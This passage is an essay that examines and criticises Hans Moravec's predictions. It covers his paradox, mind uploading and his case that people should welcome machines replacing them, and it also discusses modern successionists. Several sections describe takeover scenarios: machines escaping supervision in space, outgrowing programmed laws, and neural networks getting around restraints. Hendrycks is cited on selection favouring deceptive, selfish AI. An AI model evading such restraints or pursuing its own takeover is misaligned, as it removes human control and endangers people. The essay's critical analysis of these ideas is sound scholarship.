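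A bigger problem for Moravec is that machines could reason, the main ability of his fourth generation of robots, before they could handle everyday objects, the main ability of his first. He thought machines would have to learn about the world through robot bodies before they could reason about it broadly. But language models learned a great deal about kitchens and bicycles from text, without handling either. In 1991 he expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, but so far it has been the slower route.

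### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in January 2026 that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox, the claim that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for AI and vice versa. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he imagines plotting tasks by how hard they are for people and for AI. Many would be easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging an image's brightness. Many others would be hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they discuss the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. He argues that leaving out the rest creates the apparent pattern.

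This is a good objection to the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. OpenAI's other mathematical work in 2026 supports the objection. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that the model solved or made progress on 372. More than 90% of the problems were hard for the model too, at least on a first attempt.

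The objection applies less to what Moravec wrote, because he compared a few named skills and made no claim about all possible tasks. Erdil defends a weaker version, that difficulty for people is at best weakly related to difficulty for AI. That version is consistent with Narayanan's plot, but it doesn't predict which ability will come next.

How hard a task is for a machine also depends on how well the machine has to do it. IT World Canada quotes Moravec as saying it is "much, much harder for a computer to vacuum the rug than to prove theorems". By 2002 people could buy a robot that vacuumed rugs tolerably by bumping around the room, but computers were still far from being able to prove the theorems that made headlines in 2026. Programs had proved easy theorems since the 1950s, so Moravec's comparison holds only if it is between easy theorems and thorough vacuuming.

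Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. He suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without all the abilities beneath it, and that AI reasons well only in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. The proofs of 2026 make AI reasoning harder to dismiss, but they don't settle the matter, because legal arguments can't be checked the way a computer can check a proof.

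He also warns against taking comfort from the paradox. Vision was the standard example of a hard problem until the breakthrough of 2012, and robotics could improve just as suddenly.

### Evolution or missing data?

Many roboticists now give a simpler reason for the delay: language models had the internet to learn from, and robots have nothing like it. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg put the difference at 100,000 years, about how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading twelve trillion words at 240 words a minute, day and night, would take 95,000 years. At two minutes each, the 26,000 robot demonstrations in *ALOHA Unleashed* would take about five weeks.

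Moravec might answer that this is his own explanation in modern terms. He described the brain's sensory and motor regions as holding a billion years of experience, and a robot starts without it. But by his own estimate, the human genome holds only a few billion bits, less than a gigabyte, so evolution cannot have passed on much detailed experience. Evolution may instead have given people bodies and brains that learn to move with very little practice. In that case, better learning methods could make up for some of the missing data.

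Comparing walking with folding clothes partly tests the idea that older skills are harder for machines. Walking is hundreds of millions of years old, while people have worn clothes for perhaps 100,000 years, about as long as Moravec allows for abstract thought. If a skill's age decided its difficulty, robots should have learned to fold shirts before they could walk. They learned to walk first, and in April 2025 a humanoid robot finished a half marathon in Beijing in two hours and 40 minutes. Robots can practise walking millions of times in simulation, but cloth is hard to simulate accurately. This favours the data explanation, although Moravec could say that folding depends on hands and eyes that are much older than clothes.

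Researchers could further test whether robots are limited mainly by computing power or by data. They could train networks of several sizes on the same demonstrations, and then train one size on ten or a hundred times as many. If computing power is the main limit, the larger networks should perform better without new data. If data is the main limit, making the networks larger should soon stop helping, and robots should improve quickly once thousands of them work in homes and share what they record.

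Housework may also be harder for machines because it demands more reliability, and neither result would rule this out. Solving 9% of a list of open problems is a major achievement in mathematics, but nobody would keep a robot that broke one plate in ten. Moravec found that customers sent back robots that fell down the stairs after a month of faultless work. If reliability is what holds robots back, they should succeed at sorting parcels, where dropping an item does little harm, years before they can be trusted with the dishes, even though the movements are much the same.

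## Should people welcome machines that replace them?

Moravec expected machines to overtake people and eventually take their place, and he thought people should be glad about it. Moravec had most of the case ready in the last part of his 1978 essay, and he went on adding to it until *Robot*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Machines will come to think as well as people do.
2. They will then cost less than people to produce and maintain, work in places where keeping a person alive is expensive, and redesign themselves, while human biology hardly changes.
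3. Societies compete, much as organisms do. Those with more machines and fewer people will expand faster, because the people will be "a parasitic drag".
4. The ratio of people to machines will therefore approach zero.
5. The machines will descend from our culture, though not from our genes. For their own benefit they will probably keep what we know, including the information in our minds and genes.
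6. Sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or an exploding sun will finish off a humanity that stays as it is. More capable descendants would have a better chance.
7. People die anyway, and only their children and their culture outlast them. They should want that culture to become as capable as possible.

The prediction about the ratio could come true without the human population shrinking. Suppose there is one machine for every million people, and the number of machines doubles every year while the number of people stays the same. After 20 years the numbers are about equal, and after 40 there are about a million machines for each person, so the human share is close to zero.

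Moravec later predicted something worse. *Mind Children* compares people to aged parents who "silently fade away". *Robot* describes how this could happen in a completely free market, where robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He told Platt in 1995 that machines in space would eventually want the Earth as well, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He did not consider this a demise, arguing that a new generation of children doesn't mean the extinction of the adults. But in his account people die because of the machines they created, which does not usually happen to parents.

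The argument from disasters gives little reason to hurry. The sun will not explode, and it should leave the Earth habitable for about another billion years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of human extinction from all natural causes at about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilization that spent a few hundred years preparing its successors would run very little risk of being wiped out by a natural disaster first.

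### Moving a mind into a machine

In 1978 Moravec proposed what is now called mind uploading as a way for "the egomaniacs among us" to keep up with the machines. The patient lies awake next to a computer while a surgeon, probably a robot, examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that simulates it. Fine wires give the program the same inputs as the neurons. The surgeon fits tiny relays around the clump so the patient can switch between the neurons and the simulation by pressing a button. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon permanently connects the simulation and removes the neurons. The surgeon repeats this until the whole mind runs on the computer, without the patient ever losing a train of thought.

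The patient could then think a thousand times faster, keep backup copies, travel to the moon by radio and merge memories with other people. In the grislier version in *Mind Children*, which the philosophy blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009) quotes, the surgeon's hand works down to the brainstem. When it withdraws, the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies, and the patient wakes in a new body. Moravec (1986) called his proposals "real, highly desirable, possibilities" in *Dualism Through Reductionism*.

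Whether the patient survives depends on what a person is. Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that "the rest is mere jelly". He rejected what he called body-identity, the view that a person lasts only as long as the same bodily material does. The body replaces much of its material over the years anyway, which is a point in his favour.

Copies are a problem for this view. Moravec's essay allows a thousand of them, each a thinking, feeling version of the patient. They can't all be the same person once their experiences differ, and someone whose copy is already running on the moon would still object to being killed. The philosopher Derek Parfit had offered a possible answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters in survival is not strict identity but psychological continuity, which a person can have with several successors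 at once. At least for someone who can believe this, an upload could be as good as survival.

*30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), drafted for an interview with him that year, asks whether gradual replacement solves the identity problem or just makes the copy easier to accept. On Moravec's own terms, it seems only to make the copy easier to accept. If reading out a program and restarting it on the moon preserves the person, gradual replacement is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, survival requires more than the pattern.

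Moravec came to doubt that uploading would keep anyone human. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined uploads and AIs living in a vast computer network and trading their work for memory and computing time. He argued that a human mind goes mad without a body, so an upload would need a simulated body and surroundings. He estimated that a brain would take under 10¹⁵ bits and a person with immediate surroundings about 10¹⁸, a thousand times as much. Because AIs would not need this simulation, he compared an upload competing with them to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

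To economize, the upload would first cut back its simulated body and then replace its own mental processes with better programs bought from the AIs. Moravec concluded that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss, in *Uploading*, quotes this and adds, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." Moravec could reply that people also change a great deal over an ordinary life. But in 1978 he had presented uploading as a way for people to avoid being left behind by machines, and by 1992 he expected it to gradually turn them into the machines they were competing with.

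### Laws and taxes for robot companies

Moravec did want to protect people for a while. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, which discusses a planned book, Blair asked him what would happen to workers. He proposed taxing automated companies to pay pensions and gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. International rules would make a robot company that settled in a poor country pay taxes to the people there. He admitted that redistribution went against his "free-market reflexes", but he saw no point in giving people incentives to work harder when even their best work would be no match for the machines.

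In *Robot* the companies are machines built to obey the law. When Platt suggested that they would look for loopholes, Moravec added antitrust rules to break up the largest companies and a policing system in which law-abiding companies would suppress rogue ones. Platt said this still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he called writing these laws the most important thing humanity would ever do. The Futurist (1999) described the future in *Robot* as a long, idyllic retirement in which people might have the status of pets or of animals in a nature preserve.

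Moravec expected people to lose control of the machines in space. Companies would move factories and dangerous research to the asteroids, where materials are plentiful and nobody regulates noise or pollution. Then a company would go bankrupt and leave its research division running without supervision. He called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". It would evolve quickly, use up the matter and sunlight around it, and spread back towards the Earth.

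Control might fail sooner than that. In his 1991 essay, Moravec wrote that robots would "slowly develop a volition and purposes of their own" while people came to depend on them completely. A law written into a machine's program is not much protection if the machine can outgrow it and people depend on the machine too much to switch it off.

In April 2026, after nearly two decades of public silence, Moravec gave an interview to *New York* magazine. According to an account on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he said that AI is broadly on the course he forecast and will not take much longer. But he had wrongly expected people to build it from purpose-built modules, each containing a skill or permitting or forbidding a behaviour, so that they would decide every detail of a machine's motives. He had thought neural networks were a kind of cargo cult, copying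 the look of the brain without understanding it, and he was astonished when they could suddenly pass the Turing test.

According to Huxiu, Moravec now doubts that restraints on machines will work, because neural networks already get around them, and he thinks people will have to make way for machines regardless. He no longer wants to upload himself, which he said sounds uncomfortable and a little painful.

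So Moravec gave up on the restraints but kept the conclusion. This weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, called intelligent machines children of our minds because they would learn our skills and "share our goals and values". He could be fairly sure of that as long as people were going to write the goals. If training produces motives that nobody chose, the machines may inherit a great deal of human knowledge but very little of what people wanted. He might answer, correctly, that language models have absorbed more human culture from text than any programmer could have typed in, but a machine can know what people value without valuing it.

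### Can anyone refuse?

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, responded to *Robot* in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He agreed that robots could drive people to extinction and concluded that researchers should stop before building them. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents. He also rejected Moravec's comparison of robots to offspring, writing that "the robots would in no sense be our children".

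The precedents are mixed. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme for years. AI is also far more profitable than germ warfare, so more people would want to cheat. But training the largest models takes enormous data centres and chips from a handful of factories, which are easier to watch than a laboratory.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, almost entirely accepts Moravec's premise about competition. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection needs only variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread, and that AI systems have all three. He expects companies and armies that hand decisions to AI to beat those that don't, and the AI systems best at gaining influence to spread, which may include deceptive and selfish ones. Moravec expected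 much the same process to produce humanity's heirs, but Hendrycks sees no reason why it would select for anything people care about. He proposes to resist it by designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

Moravec thought resistance was hopeless. He told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and in 1978 he called holding back machine culture "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". But his own plan has governments taxing robot companies, breaking them up and policing them for decades. Such governments could also stop a company from launching self-copying factories to the asteroids. They might fail, but Moravec never explained why they would fail at this most important task and succeed at the others.

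### Successors that feel nothing

Moravec's standard for consciousness was easy to meet. He told Blair that a robot would need a model of other agents' feelings to predict what they do. If it applied the same model to its own behaviour, it would describe itself as loving or afraid, and he thought this came very close to human consciousness. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he even credited a chess program with a consciousness that was "pure chess". The successors would certainly be conscious by this standard, but so was the chess software of 1992, so few people would be consoled to know that the machines inheriting the universe met it.

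The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed *Mind Children* under the title *Matter Over Mind* (1990) and, according to Platt, used the word "horrific" twice. He had just published *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), in which he argued that no computation amounts to understanding. Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so they must be doing something other than following rules. If he is right, a simulated brain would at best imitate the patient.

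Most logicians reject the argument because it works only if mathematicians know their own reasoning is consistent, and they don't. The machine proofs of 2026 also make it harder to believe that mathematics requires something computers lack, but neither point shows that a computer feels anything.

The button in Moravec's operating theatre doesn't show it either. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), the philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose experience shrinks away as chips replace neurons, while the patient still says that all is well. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that such a patient would be thinking clearly yet be badly wrong about their own experience, which he found hard to believe. This is probably Moravec's best argument, but it applies to a faithful copy of a human brain and much less to a machine designed differently.

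Bostrom worried that competition could eliminate consciousness even if machines are capable of it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described minds handing over one function after another to more efficient modules until nobody is left to enjoy the results, and called this "a Disneyland without children". Moravec had described a very similar outcome in 1992, in which uploaded minds replace their thoughts with programs bought from AIs, and he thought it was wonderful. Whether he was right depends on whether those programs feel anything, and nobody knows how to test for that.

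### Today's successionists

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known modern case for succession. Lovely reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that Sutton said AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton was quoting the first phrase from *Robot*, where Moravec goes on to say that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

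On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, Sutton gave the argument in four parts: humanity has no single government that could decide the matter, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He thought people could choose to see the result as their offspring and be proud of it. Patel replied that parents still try to give their children good values, even though they can't control them. Sutton accepted this and added that he would want any change to be voluntary. Nothing in his four-part argument makes that likely.

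Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and media company, is more selective about which machines should replace us. He calls for a "worthy successor", a machine so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. Moravec (1993) had used the same phrase in *The Age of Robots*. The machine would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. Faggella doubts that a race between companies will produce such a machine, so he wants governments to coordinate first, which in practice puts him closer to Hendrycks than to Moravec.

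Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that people building a technology that may replace humanity are drawn to the belief that replacement is good because it eases the discomfort of seeing themselves as villains. This is a reason to give less weight to the belief's popularity among AI developers, though it doesn't make the belief false. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where the host told guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, treats this kind of promise as a techno-utopian dream of escaping the body and traces it to Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

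### The people already here

In the 2026 interview, Moravec recalled debating the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum in Germany before an audience that clearly sided with Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum said they were basically discussing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts forever.

That is a poor answer, because no person lasts forever either, and killing people is still wrong. Moravec gave Platt a better answer when he said that nobody would force the machines on anyone. People would buy a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to love them. But buying a robot is not agreeing to the end of humanity, and people who never buy one get the same future as everyone else. When Platt asked about people who object, Moravec said they would "get used to it".

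A successionist can still argue that the machines' lives might be so numerous and rich that they outweigh the wishes of eight billion people. Lovely reports that the Google co-founder Larry Page has dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist". But someone who wants to go on living, and wants their children to, isn't claiming that humans matter more than other beings. The machines also wouldn't need the Earth. It intercepts about one part in two billion of the sun's light, so a civilization that spread through the solar system could leave people the whole planet and give up very little sunlight.

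Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2024 essay that machines might take the Earth even if they could easily spare it. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune would be about $77, and Arnault doesn't give that to everyone who asks. People would therefore have good reason to stop machines from becoming able to take the Earth.
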